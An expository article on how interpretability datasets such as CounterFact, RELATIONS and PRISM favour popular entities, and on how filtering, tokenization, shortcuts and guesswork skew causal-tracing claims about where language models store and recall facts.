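# Popularity bias in the datasets behind interpretability claims

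## What interpretability claims are and why rare cases could break them

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by studying their internal computations. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, researchers usually choose one narrow behavior, such as recalling a person's birthplace. They measure or alter the numbers the model computes while producing its answer, then draw a conclusion about the mechanism. Their examples tend to be famous people, capital cities and common English words. Training text contains far more about these than about nearly everything else, so a conclusion that is correct for them can be wrong or untested for rarer cases.

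Suppose a team studies the prompt "Barack Obama was born in" and concludes that the model retrieves "Honolulu" in its middle layers, while processing the last token of his name. Obama's name appears very often in training text. The model may well also complete the same prompt correctly for a village schoolteacher with only a hundred mentions on the whole web. But it might use a different mechanism to retrieve her birthplace, and the team can't rule that out by experimenting only on presidents.

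### From activations to claims

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the vector at every token, partly by using information from earlier tokens, and the final vector at the last token determines the model's prediction of the next token. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

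Researchers find out which activations matter by swapping them between runs, a technique called activation patching. A researcher runs the model on the Obama prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on "Angela Merkel was born in", where the answer is Hamburg. During the second run, the researcher replaces one activation, say at layer 15 on the last token of Merkel's name, with the corresponding activation from the Obama run. If the prediction changes from Hamburg to Honolulu, that activation carried information that decides the answer. Repeating the swap at every layer and token shows where the information travels.

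Maps like this support claims about location, such as that the model stores or retrieves a fact in certain layers and not in others. Causal tracing, a variant of patching, is the best-known source of these claims. A fact here has a subject, a relation and an object, as in France, capital, Paris. A stronger kind of claim, about linear structure, is that one simple operation, such as multiplication by a fixed matrix, takes the activation for any country to its capital. A circuit is a small set of model components and connections that reproduces the model's behavior on one task. Researchers grade a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's output when run on its own.

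Two more kinds of claim depend on a second, smaller network or classifier. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a feature, and researchers usually give it a short label, such as "US presidents". A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true.

All of these claims generalize from a sample. A researcher starts with a template, a fixed sentence with a slot, such as "[X] was born in". They fill the slot with different names and then make a claim about how the model recalls birthplaces. The finding transfers if it also holds for other kinds of input.

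### Head and long tail

The few items that appear very often in training text make up the head, and the many that appear rarely make up the long tail. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition of the long tail in the literature they surveyed. They include rare entities, specialist expertise, poorly digitized history and low-resource languages (those with little text in the training data). *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a benchmark of factual knowledge, divides entities by their share of total popularity. In its worked example, one entity with a popularity score of 8 is the head, three with scores of 4, 2 and 2 are the "torso", and eight with scores of 1 each are the tail. Each group's scores total 8, but the tail holds two-thirds of the twelve entities.

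Frequencies in real text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the item at rank *k* appears in proportion to 1/*k*^*a*. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated the exponent *a* at 1.23 for some 65,000 scholarly concepts. At that value, the hundredth concept appears about 1/290 as often as the first. Country names are similarly skewed. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2, a model with public training data, and found that a small group, including the United States and France, appeared far more often than the others.

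The best figures for entities in general come from He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*. They searched Dolma, the 11-terabyte corpus behind the OLMo models, for the names in a large subset of Wikidata, a public database of facts. About two-thirds of the English-named entities appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times. The count includes only entities with a Wikidata entry, so the true tail is longer.

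Interpretability test sets can be far up this curve, partly because researchers often discard facts that the model gets wrong. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) gives corpus counts for its own set of probing facts. In its relations about topics such as places and sports, the average number of mentions per entity ranges from about 32,000 (who plays which sport) to about 190,000 (countries and their official languages). A few very frequently mentioned entities can raise an average, and the counts are not strictly comparable with those from Dolma, but the schoolteacher with a hundred mentions is still far below this range.

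### Popularity proxies and their blind spots

Outside researchers cannot count how often a name appears in a closed model's training data, so they estimate it with a popularity proxy, usually the number of views of the matching Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) used page views because counting entities across billions of tokens took a lot of computation or gave noisy results, and because models such as GPT-3 were released without their training data. Page views measure how often people look up a name, which may differ from how often it appears in the text a model learns from.

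*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares page views for 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products with how often each is mentioned in the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.76 overall but 0.10 among the rarest entities. For rare people and rare places, it was practically zero.

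The overall figure overstates how well the proxy works, because the sample for each type of entity included only the 200 rarest and the 200 most common out of 5,000. A proxy that put every entity in the correct half but ordered each half at random would score 0.75 on such a sample. Correlations also shrink within any narrow slice, so the 0.10 somewhat understates the proxy's accuracy. The two figures suggest that page views separate famous entities from obscure ones quite well but hardly rank the obscure ones at all. A study that uses page views to compare "rare" with "very rare" names may be sorting them by noise.

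Another proxy for popularity is the number of statements Wikidata holds about an entity. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) used it to divide 10,000 Wikipedia subjects into three groups. Of these subjects, 62% had fewer than 20 statements, 33% had 20 to 49, and 5% had 50 or more. Statement counts partly reflect what volunteer editors like to record. The benchmark also included only subjects with at least ten statements and an article of at least 2,000 characters, so its low-popularity group is still well documented by web standards.

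Counting mentions in the training text is the most direct measure when that text is public, but mentions are hard to identify. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labeled the entities throughout English Wikipedia and trained small models on the result. A text search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also returns the city and the animal. Adding aliases made the search worse. As it returned more passages, the share about the right entity fell as low as 27%, compared with more than 97% using the labels.

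An entity may also be common under one name and rare under another, so *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts entities and their individual names separately. It leaves out names with a count of zero, since a zero may only mean that the software failed to link the name to its entity. This is sensible, but it removes the rarest names from the analysis.

A deeper limit is that popularity belongs to entities, whereas interpretability claims mostly concern facts. A famous person can have an obscure spouse, for example. He et al. asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model about marriages between a person with over 100,000 mentions and one with under 1,000. The model recognized 71% of them when the question named the famous partner first and 45% when the order was reversed. The subject's page views alone cannot capture this. Gottesman et al. found that the number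 of passages mentioning both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than page views or counts of either entity alone.

### Accuracy falls with rarity

Models do worse on rare facts, whichever proxy for frequency is used. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the entity in a trivia question and its answer. As the count went from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55%. The count was rough, because only about 60% of 300 documents checked by hand contained anything relevant. Question difficulty alone does not explain the pattern, because human accuracy on a second question set was highest where documents were fewest. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for some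 questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which is good evidence that document frequency affects accuracy.

Mallen and colleagues reported that GPT-3 answered only 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, their set of 14,000, and that much smaller models did nearly as well. Size seemed to help with the head and not the tail. Newer measurements change that picture. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, quality on a scale from 0 to 1 fits

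quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The two variables explain 60% of the variance. By these coefficients, a model ten times larger gains as much as a topic with roughly 1,600 times as many papers. Larger models also correctly recalled less-cited papers, so scale does reach into the tail.

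Scores on rare topics improve slowly with model size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change (about 1.2 million works) and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works). The formula implies that closing this gap would take about 50 trillion parameters. The task itself probably explains some of the gap, since it is easier to find ten real references among a million works than among 32. The study is also observational and covers only English references.

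A model can state fewer facts about rare subjects without becoming much less accurate. When Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 for everything it could state about an entity, its output covered 24% of the reference facts for the least popular group and 39% for the most popular. The share of its statements that the references supported differed little between the two groups, at 76% and 79%.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested for storage by giving a model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to a fact and checking whether the model could supply the missing piece. The paper tested recall with ordinary questions, in two phrasings and in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without step-by-step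 reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. So for frontier models, much of the long-tail problem on Wikipedia is a failure to recall stored facts. The schoolteacher may have no Wikipedia page, and for her the storage gap could be much wider.

### Three explanations for a result that weakens

If a claim about how a model recalls facts holds for presidents but holds less well for rarely mentioned people, the simplest explanation is that the model lacks the facts about them. Imagine a beekeeper, Tomas Relling, whose birthplace occurs once in the training text. A researcher patches activations at every layer and finds that none matters much. The model was guessing a large city, so there was no retrieval to locate, and the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim about retrieval. Training makes such gaps likely because,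 as Badhe and colleagues explain, a rare fact produces few updates to the model's weights, and updates from more common material can overwrite them.

A different mechanism is harder to notice because the answer may be right. A model might place the birth of a hypothetical reserve midfielder called Jón Hallsteinsson in Reykjavik because the name looks Icelandic and Reykjavik is Iceland's largest city. The model retrieves a stored fact for Obama, but here it infers a likely one. Correct guesses like this can make accuracy on rare entities look high. Mallen and colleagues saw signs of such guessing in relations such as nationality, where the name suggests the answer, and in relations with few possible answers, where models often give the most common one.

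In a method failure, the model computes the answer in the same way for rare and famous names, but the tool does not detect this for the rare ones. For example, a probe that detects whether a model has recognized a person might use a threshold set on film stars. If an obscure poet's name triggers the same internal signal at half the strength, the probe could miss it. Signals for rare names may be weak because models appear to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. In the account that Smith and colleagues use to motivate their formula, rare concepts are the first to become too weak to distinguish from this interference. Tokenization can also cause method failures because it tends to keep common words whole and break rare names into fragments. A procedure that always reads the last token of a name may therefore capture all of "Obama"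 but only the end of the poet's name.

Each problem has a different remedy. If the model lacks the knowledge, it needs more training text or a way to look facts up, and an interpretability researcher should set such facts aside before judging a claim about recall. If the model uses a different mechanism for rare cases, the claim needs to be narrowed and the other mechanism studied separately. A better probe would not help there, because Hallsteinsson's birthplace is not a stored fact. If the method failed, the claim still stands and researchers need a better tool, perhaps a probe trained on rare names as well.

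Researchers can often tell the cases apart. Calderon and colleagues' passage-completion test shows whether a model has a fact that it fails to produce on request. If the model is guessing, it will still answer Reykjavik when Hallsteinsson is replaced with an invented Icelander. If the model has the fact and is not guessing, rebuilding the tool on rare names shows whether there was a signal to detect.

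## How test sets come to favor the familiar

Interpretability researchers usually start from a long list of facts or names and remove whatever would make an experiment hard to run or interpret. Most of these removals affect obscure items more than well-known ones. Four datasets show how this happens. CounterFact comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022), which introduced causal tracing. Its 21,919 records test whether an editing method can overwrite a fact inside a model. The RELATIONS dataset, from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023), covers 47 relations, 26 of them factual. The indirect-object-identification prompts come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022). In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the text stops just before that person's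 name, which should be "Mary". In 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind assembled a list of 1,500 athletes to study how a model recalls the sport each one plays.

### Entities from Wikidata

Apart from the Mary-and-John prompts, these datasets take their entities from Wikidata, and two of them build on an earlier dataset, LAMA. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced LAMA to test factual recall, with up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 Wikidata relations. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) extended LAMA's templates into ParaRel. Meng and colleagues derived CounterFact from ParaRel, and Hernandez and colleagues took 20 of their 26 factual relations from CounterFact.

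Sampling from Wikidata excludes people without an entry, like the schoolteacher. Among those with entries, however, random sampling does not favor the famous. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) complain in *BEAR* that it overrepresents obscure entities. In LAMA's relation between places and continents, the answer is "Antarctica" 72% of the time because Wikidata lists so many tiny islands near it. The BEAR benchmark instead gives preference to entities with Wikipedia pages in several languages, so that models trained on other text get a fair test. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it shifts the sample toward well-known entities.

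When test sets draw on the same source, one early filter can also affect many later results. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used CounterFact and RELATIONS to study Mamba, a model family that does not use the standard transformer architecture. Agreement between Mamba and GPT is evidence that a finding holds across architectures, but not that it holds for entities missing from both datasets.

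### One-token answers

LAMA kept only facts whose answer is a single token, from a list of about 21,000 tokens that all the tested models shared. Petroni and colleagues explain that generating longer answers requires extra settings, such as how to score candidates of different lengths, and that these would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. But tokenizers tend to split rare words, so the rule removes rare answers. Wiland and colleagues found that one BERT model's tokenizer splits 32% of the names of 194 UN member countries, and RoBERTa's splits 88%. For RoBERTa, the rule would discard an average of 63% of the facts in each LAMA relation, including every fact about who plays which instrument. ParaRel kept only facts whose answer was a single token in all of its models, which left 26,813 facts.

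CounterFact favors familiar answers more than familiar subjects. It has 20,391 different subjects but only 749 different answers, or about 27 subjects per answer. An obscure person can be included if the answer is common, like "French" or "London". For BERT-large, Petroni and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of times the *answer* appeared in the training text, but not with mentions of the subject. A dataset with rare subjects and common answers may therefore be easier than you would expect from its subjects.

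A few answers also dominate. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) notes that more than half of LAMA's answers about native languages are French. Someone who always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22% on LAMA's Wikidata facts, compared with 32% for BERT-large.

The other datasets handle answer length differently. Hernandez and colleagues allowed long answers but checked only the first token, so a model could get credit for "New" whether it was about to write "New York" or "New Delhi". They also left out presidents' birth and election years when testing LLaMA-13B, whose tokenizer splits years into digits. Wang and colleagues required every name, place and object to be one token, so their prompts cannot show how the model handles names split into several tokens. They needed this because they disabled parts of the model by replacing activations with averages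 over many prompts, which only works if the tokens line up. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names.

Researchers can drop the one-token rule, which is a convenience. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) rebuilt LAMA's 41 relations and kept multi-token answers such as "Ball Aerospace & Technologies", because anyone who uses a model to fill gaps in a database cannot know in advance how long the missing answers are.

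### Fixed templates, in English

LAMA has one handwritten template per relation. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings would give better or worse results, and they treat their scores as a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge. ParaRel, which has 328 templates for 38 relations, shows how loose that bound can be. BERT-large gave the same answer to two wordings of a fact only 61% of the time. For example, it correctly gave Amsterdam as the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a seventeenth-century Dutch statesman, when the template used "was born in", but it gave Madagascar for "is native to" and Luxembourg for a third wording. A researcher who tested only one of the last two wordings would count this fact as missing from the model.

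CounterFact gives each fact one main prompt and two paraphrases. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, most of them about one person giving something to another, and varied them by swapping the order of the names. Nanda and colleagues used a single format that begins with one worked example about golf. None of these prompts resembles messy text such as forum posts or badly scanned letters.

Reliance on English narrows the sample further. *X-FACTR* (2020) had to extend LAMA, an English benchmark, to test other languages. Wiland and colleagues remove every Wikidata entity that has no English label. This would exclude a singer whose only label is in Amharic, even if Ethiopian newspapers mention her often.

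### Keeping only what the model gets right

The last filter keeps only facts that the model gets right, and it probably favors popular entities the most. For causal tracing, Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue prompts from CounterFact, kept those where the right answer appeared before any other capitalized word, and sampled 1,000 of them. Hernandez and colleagues kept the facts that each model got right, which for GPT-J meant 4,652 of 9,696 factual examples. Nanda and colleagues started with several thousand athletes and kept those for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

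Wang and colleagues did not need this filter. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. This measure is lenient because it compares only two words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on the same task and studies the failures.

Filtering makes sense because patching can't locate a fact the model lacks, such as Tomas Relling's birthplace. If half of the prompts asked for such facts, the average result would mix recall with guesswork, and a real storage site could look weak.

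Keeping only the subjects a model answers correctly about removes more rare subjects than popular ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), LLaMA-3-8B gave correct answers for 5% of the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 52% of those with the most. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 subjects from each group. After filtering, 50 rare and 520 popular subjects remain, so the rare share falls from 50% to 9%. Any average over the 570 mostly reflects the popular subjects. The rare group is also too small for precise conclusions. If half of its members show some effect, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 4 for the popular group. The researcher would have to start with 10,400 rare subjects to end up with 520.

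The 50 are also likely to include many lucky guesses, like the one about Hallsteinsson's birthplace. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that existing interpretations of language models do not separate such guesses from recall. If guesses are right 3% of the time when the model lacks the fact, about 29 of the 50 rare survivors (more than half) are guesses, compared with about 15 of the 520 popular ones (3%).

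Nanda and colleagues saw this problem in their own data. They note that if the model guessed at random among three sports for 1,000 athletes it had not learned about, the filter would select the 333 it happened to get right. They set the 50% threshold to reduce this effect. The threshold should remove low-confidence guesses, but a confident guess based on a name that hints at the sport would still pass.

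The counts for RELATIONS suggest that guessable facts are also kept more often in that dataset. GPT-J named the correct continent for roughly 84% of landmarks and the correct native language for 78% of people, but the correct mother for only 18% and the correct occupation for 16%. Merullo, Smith and colleagues reused the dataset in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) but dropped the continent relation because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

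A filtered dataset can still support the conclusion that when a model answers a certain kind of prompt correctly, it typically uses a particular mechanism. That conclusion applies only to facts that passed the filter, so it excludes facts the model gets wrong and facts it would have produced only with another wording. It may not hold for the 50 rare facts that passed either, since the model could use another mechanism for all of them and the average would barely change. Reporting results for rare and common facts separately takes little extra work and would reveal a large difference.

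Some experiments don't need part of the filter. The linear method of Hernandez and colleagues fits a map from subject to answer on eight examples, and Merullo and colleagues found that the method worked just as well when the model had got those examples wrong. Saynova and colleagues filter more finely. They build a separate dataset for each model and sort the model's predictions into exact recall, shortcuts such as name cues, guesswork and ordinary language modeling.

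### What a fair comparison must control

Suppose a researcher patches the remaining examples for both common and rare subjects and finds effects half as large for the rare ones. Rarity may have changed the mechanism, but the groups differ in several other ways that could produce the same result.

Name length can confound comparisons between familiar and rare subjects, because rare names often have more tokens, which the model has to combine before it can retrieve any facts. For athletes with two-token names, Nanda and colleagues could replace the model's first two layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and lose only a little accuracy. They did not show this for longer names. Meng and colleagues usually found the decisive activations on the last token of the subject, but for "Mitsubishi Electric" they were on "Mitsubishi". Such cases may be more common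 among long names. Researchers can control for length by comparing names with equal numbers of tokens, as circuit studies do when they match name length across frequency bands.

The relation also affects accuracy. RELATIONS contains 24 countries and their capitals, and 994 people and their mothers. GPT-J gets every capital right and most of the mothers wrong. Comparing common and rare subjects across the two relations combined would largely compare recall of capitals with recall of mothers. Rare and common subjects should therefore come from the same relation, ideally with equally common answers, so that guessing is equally easy in both groups.

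Model confidence is harder to deal with, because it limits how large an effect can be. In causal tracing, the researcher adds random noise to the subject's tokens so the model mostly loses the answer, then restores activations from the clean run one at a time. Across the 1,000 facts Meng and colleagues used, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% with the noise. Restoring the activation at the best layer on the subject's last token raised it to 15.0%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points out of a possible 18.5, or 35%.

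Now take a rare fact with a probability of 5% in the clean run and 1% with the noise. If the same layer contributed exactly the same share, restoring it would add only 1.4 points. On a chart scaled for famous facts, this would look like no effect at all. The usual correction is to divide by the available gap:

normalized effect = (*p*_restored − *p*_noisy) / (*p*_clean − *p*_noisy)

Both facts then score 35%. But the correction makes the rare fact's score more sensitive to measurement error, because an error of one point is about 5% of the gap for the famous fact and 25% for the rare one.

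Wang and colleagues instead measure the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Their average difference of 3.56 means that the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. This ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny, so the measure suits rare facts better. But the researcher has to choose a wrong answer to compare against, and for a birthplace there is no obvious choice.

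A weak effect can also be real. In one low-confidence example from Meng and colleagues, the prompt asks which instrument a musician plays. No group of layers at the musician's name was decisive, and the model seemed to guess "piano" from the word "performing" rather than recall the fact, which rescaling would not change. Another option is to match rare and common facts by the probability of the answer, but low confidence is partly a result of rarity, so matching removes some of the difference under study. Matching shows only whether the mechanism differs when the model is equally sure. A careful study would report results with and without matching.

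Keeping only the facts a model gets right remains a problem even when the researcher applies the same rule to popular and rare facts. The model can get a popular fact right because it has seen it many times, but a rare one is more often kept for some other reason, such as a revealing name or a common answer. The rare facts that are kept will then be easier to guess on average, and a difference caused by guessing will look like a difference caused by rarity. Invented names help identify the guesses, as with the imaginary Icelander. Requiring the right answer under several wordings also removes some guesses, though it shrinks the group of 50 further.

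### Counting mentions and planting them

All of these comparisons need a good measure of rarity, and substitutes for counting can be very inaccurate. *FACTPROP*, a graph of facts drawn from Wikipedia, scores entities by how many facts point to them. Apple the company scores 467 and apple the fruit scores 4, though the fruit is also well known.

When the training data are public, researchers can directly count the documents that contain a name, or both a subject and its answer. The search tool WIMBD ("What's in My Big Data?") does this with indexes of Dolma and of the Pile, GPT-J's training text. The number of documents containing both subject and answer is only a rough guide to how often the text states the fact, as it was for Kandpal and colleagues.

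Document counts slightly overstate how often a subject and its answer appear together in training, because long documents are cut into sequences of fixed length. A subject on page 1 and an answer on page 40 may never be in the same sequence. Merullo and colleagues wrote a tool, Batch Search, that counts pairs within the actual training sequences. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors. The counts were very close to WIMBD's, with a slope of 0.94 between the two, so the simpler WIMBD is usually good enough for a finished model. Batch Search is more useful for following a model through training, because it can count how often a fact had appeared in OLMo's training data after 41 billion tokens and again after 2 trillion. The same fact can be rare at one point and common at another, with its name, relation and wording unchanged. The model also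 improves in other ways between those points, so a comparison through time needs to control for those improvements.

Even exact counts only describe the frequencies that happened to occur. A famous person differs from an unknown one in many ways, and matching can deal only with the differences a researcher thinks of. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers have to set it themselves. Kandpal and colleagues did this in one direction in their deletion test, by removing documents about some questions and retraining. A more complete design plants facts about invented people in the training text of a small model. The researcher makes up, say, 4,000 people with birthplaces and employers and randomly assigns each one to appear 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Because the assignment is random, the four groups have similar names and relations, and their answers are equally guessable. If patching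 then points to different layers for the people who appeared 10 times and those who appeared 1,000 times, frequency is the cause.

Even with random assignment, the model will be less confident about the rare people and will get more of them wrong, so researchers still need to normalize effects and report results separately. They also need to vary frequency without changing anything else. Elazar and colleagues compared RoBERTa models trained on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens. The model trained on the least text was more consistent across wordings than those trained on 10 million and 100 million tokens. But it also had far fewer parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether the amount of text or the model's size was responsible.

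The main weakness of planted facts is that they are artificial. A thousand short biographies of an invented person are more uniform than a thousand real mentions, which include jokes, captions and passing references. A small model may also store rare facts in ways that a large one does not. Gottesman and colleagues trained small models on labeled Wikipedia text, which provides real sentences and precise counts but no random assignment. The two approaches have different weaknesses, so a frequency effect that appears in both would be hard to dismiss.

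## Locating, editing and erasing facts

The best-known claim about factual recall is that language models keep facts in their middle layers and retrieve them at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues made this claim in 2022, based on causal tracing. If it held for every fact, an engineer would know where in the model to check, correct or delete one. Later experiments support it for fairly well-known facts that a model recalls reliably, but not for answers that the model guesses or infers from a name. None of the studies below tests it separately on rare facts that the model demonstrably knows.

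### How causal tracing works

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the activation at each token separately. Causal tracing estimates how much each part contributes to an answer.

GPT-2 XL, for example, completes "Palermo is the capital of" with "Sicily". Tracing that answer takes three kinds of run:

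1. In the clean run, the researcher processes the prompt normally, saves the activations and records the probability of "Sicily", *p*_clean.
2. In the noised run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Palermo". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the dataset's subject vectors, so the model can usually no longer identify the city. The probability drops to *p*_noised.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved activation, such as the MLP output in a middle layer at the last token of "Palermo". The probability is now *p*_restored. They repeat this for every layer and token.

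The indirect effect of an activation is the probability recovered by restoring it, *p*_restored − *p*_noised. The normalized effect divides this by the size of the probability gap between the clean and noised runs. Saynova and colleagues also limit the normalized effect to between −1 and 1, because a tiny gap can otherwise produce very large scores, mostly for low-probability answers.

Meng and colleagues averaged the indirect effect over many CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The average was highest for the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token, so they concluded that these MLPs retrieve facts about the subject. Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with other methods, also using CounterFact.

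### What the CounterFact examples contain

Both groups assumed that a correct answer meant the model had recalled a fact. Saynova and colleagues checked this for the 1,209 correct completions behind the 2022 claim and found that 510 may have come from shortcuts.

They looked for two main kinds of shortcut. For prompt bias, they replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and checked whether the same answer was still among the model's ten most likely answers. "MacApp, a product created by" shows prompt bias because the wording alone suggests "Apple". For name bias, they asked the model where the subject's name is common. Giuseppe Angeli's citizenship, for example, is easy to guess from his name. They found prompt bias in 335 examples, name bias in 155 and both in 20.

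Based on Wikipedia page views from 2019, 365 of the 1,209 examples concern subjects with a popularity score below 1,000, which the model is unlikely to have memorized. Of these, 172 also have a detected shortcut. In total, 703 examples (58%) have at least one of the two problems, and only 478 (40%) have a popular subject and no detected shortcut.

These figures are rough. The filters show that a shortcut was available but can't establish that the model used it, since GPT-2 XL might actually have learned that Angeli is Italian. They also miss some shortcuts, and they cannot detect lucky guesses, because the audit had only one wording per fact.

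Some examples are unsuitable for tracing regardless of what the model knows. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject made the answer *more* likely. In others, the prompt nearly contains the answer, as when the model only has to add "hockey" to a prompt about someone who plays "the sport of ice". Eight prompts include the word "not", such as one in which a medical association's expertise is not in the field of "medicine". These passed as correct because Meng and colleagues let the model continue the prompt freely until it reached the expected word.

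### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

Saynova and colleagues tested whether the mixture matters using their PRISM datasets. Each dataset is specific to one model (GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B or Llama 2 13B) and sorts that model's predictions into four scenarios. The three factual scenarios cover seven relations, such as birthplace and field of work, each phrased in at least five ways.

| Scenario | Subject | Requirement | Example |
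|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modeling | Opening of a Wikipedia sentence | The sentence's real next word is not a name or number | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" → "book" |
| Guesswork | Real, popularity below 1,000 | Answer of the right type, among the top three for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | Invented | Same answer among the top three for at least five wordings, with one kind of shortcut detected | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
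| Exact recall | Real, popularity above 1,000 | Correct answer among the top three for at least five wordings, with no shortcut detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

They then traced 1,000 GPT-2 XL predictions from each scenario. Exact recall produced the classic peak more clearly than in the original study. Generic language modeling did not produce that peak, and the late layers at the prompt's last token mattered most. Those layers also stood out in guesswork, with a smaller rise at the subject's middle layers. Heuristics recall gave several peaks of similar height. Results for the Llama 2 models were broadly similar, although for guesswork the subject's middle layers had a slightly larger effect than the last token.

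A mixture of 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork examples also reproduced the classic peak, although two-thirds of it came from scenarios that do not clearly show that peak on their own. Averaging can produce this result. If the middle-layer MLPs restore 45% of the lost probability in exact recall and 15% in the other scenarios, the average is still about 25%, which could easily be the highest point on the chart. The distortion is worse without normalization, because exact recall tends to have the highest probabilities.

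The main comparison used the highest-probability predictions in each scenario. When Saynova and colleagues traced low-probability predictions instead, the prompt's last token had larger effects. They suggest that their test of confidence, which checks whether a model gives the same answer across different wordings, may need improvement, or that models may process low-probability answers differently. They also acknowledge that causal tracing alone cannot show whether models use different mechanisms in different scenarios or the method works less well on some of the data.

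Results from a second method make a failure of tracing alone a less likely explanation. In the published version of the paper, Saynova and colleagues stopped the prompt's last token from attending to the subject, nine layers at a time, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. The largest drop was about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. Geva and colleagues had found a drop of about 60% on the unsorted CounterFact prompts, which a mix of recall and guesswork might produce. Blocking the subject had almost no effect in heuristics recall. This is puzzling for answers that depend on the name, but the group also includes answers based on prompt cues, which do not need the subject.

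Saynova and colleagues also trained a small network to identify the scenario from a prediction's tracing results. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. A researcher could use a similar network to remove likely guesses before making a claim about recall. It would not remove every false answer, because some hallucinations use the same pathway as true recall.

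PRISM cannot show whether recall itself changes with popularity. Every exact-recall subject has a popularity score above 1,000, every guesswork subject is below that, and every heuristic subject is fictional. The cutoff makes the exact-recall group purer, but it also excludes any rare facts that the model does recall. The GPT-2 XL version also has only 191 different exact-recall facts, repeated in several wordings. Still, the experiment shows that guesses and name-based inferences can look different from recall of better-known facts.

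### Rare facts that are stored but hard to recall

How much this gap matters depends on how many rare facts models store. The storage test by Calderon and colleagues suggests that frontier models store most rare facts, at least those from Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the rare facts, but it could directly recall a much smaller share of them than of the popular ones.

The test for recall is stricter than the test for storage. A fact counts as stored if the model gets it right most of the time in either of two tasks that supply the original passage. It counts as recalled only if the model usually answers all four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. Some of the gap between storage and recall therefore comes from the definitions. But popular and rare facts are held to the same standard, so the definitions alone do not explain why the two groups differ by 21 points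 in recall and only 5 in storage.

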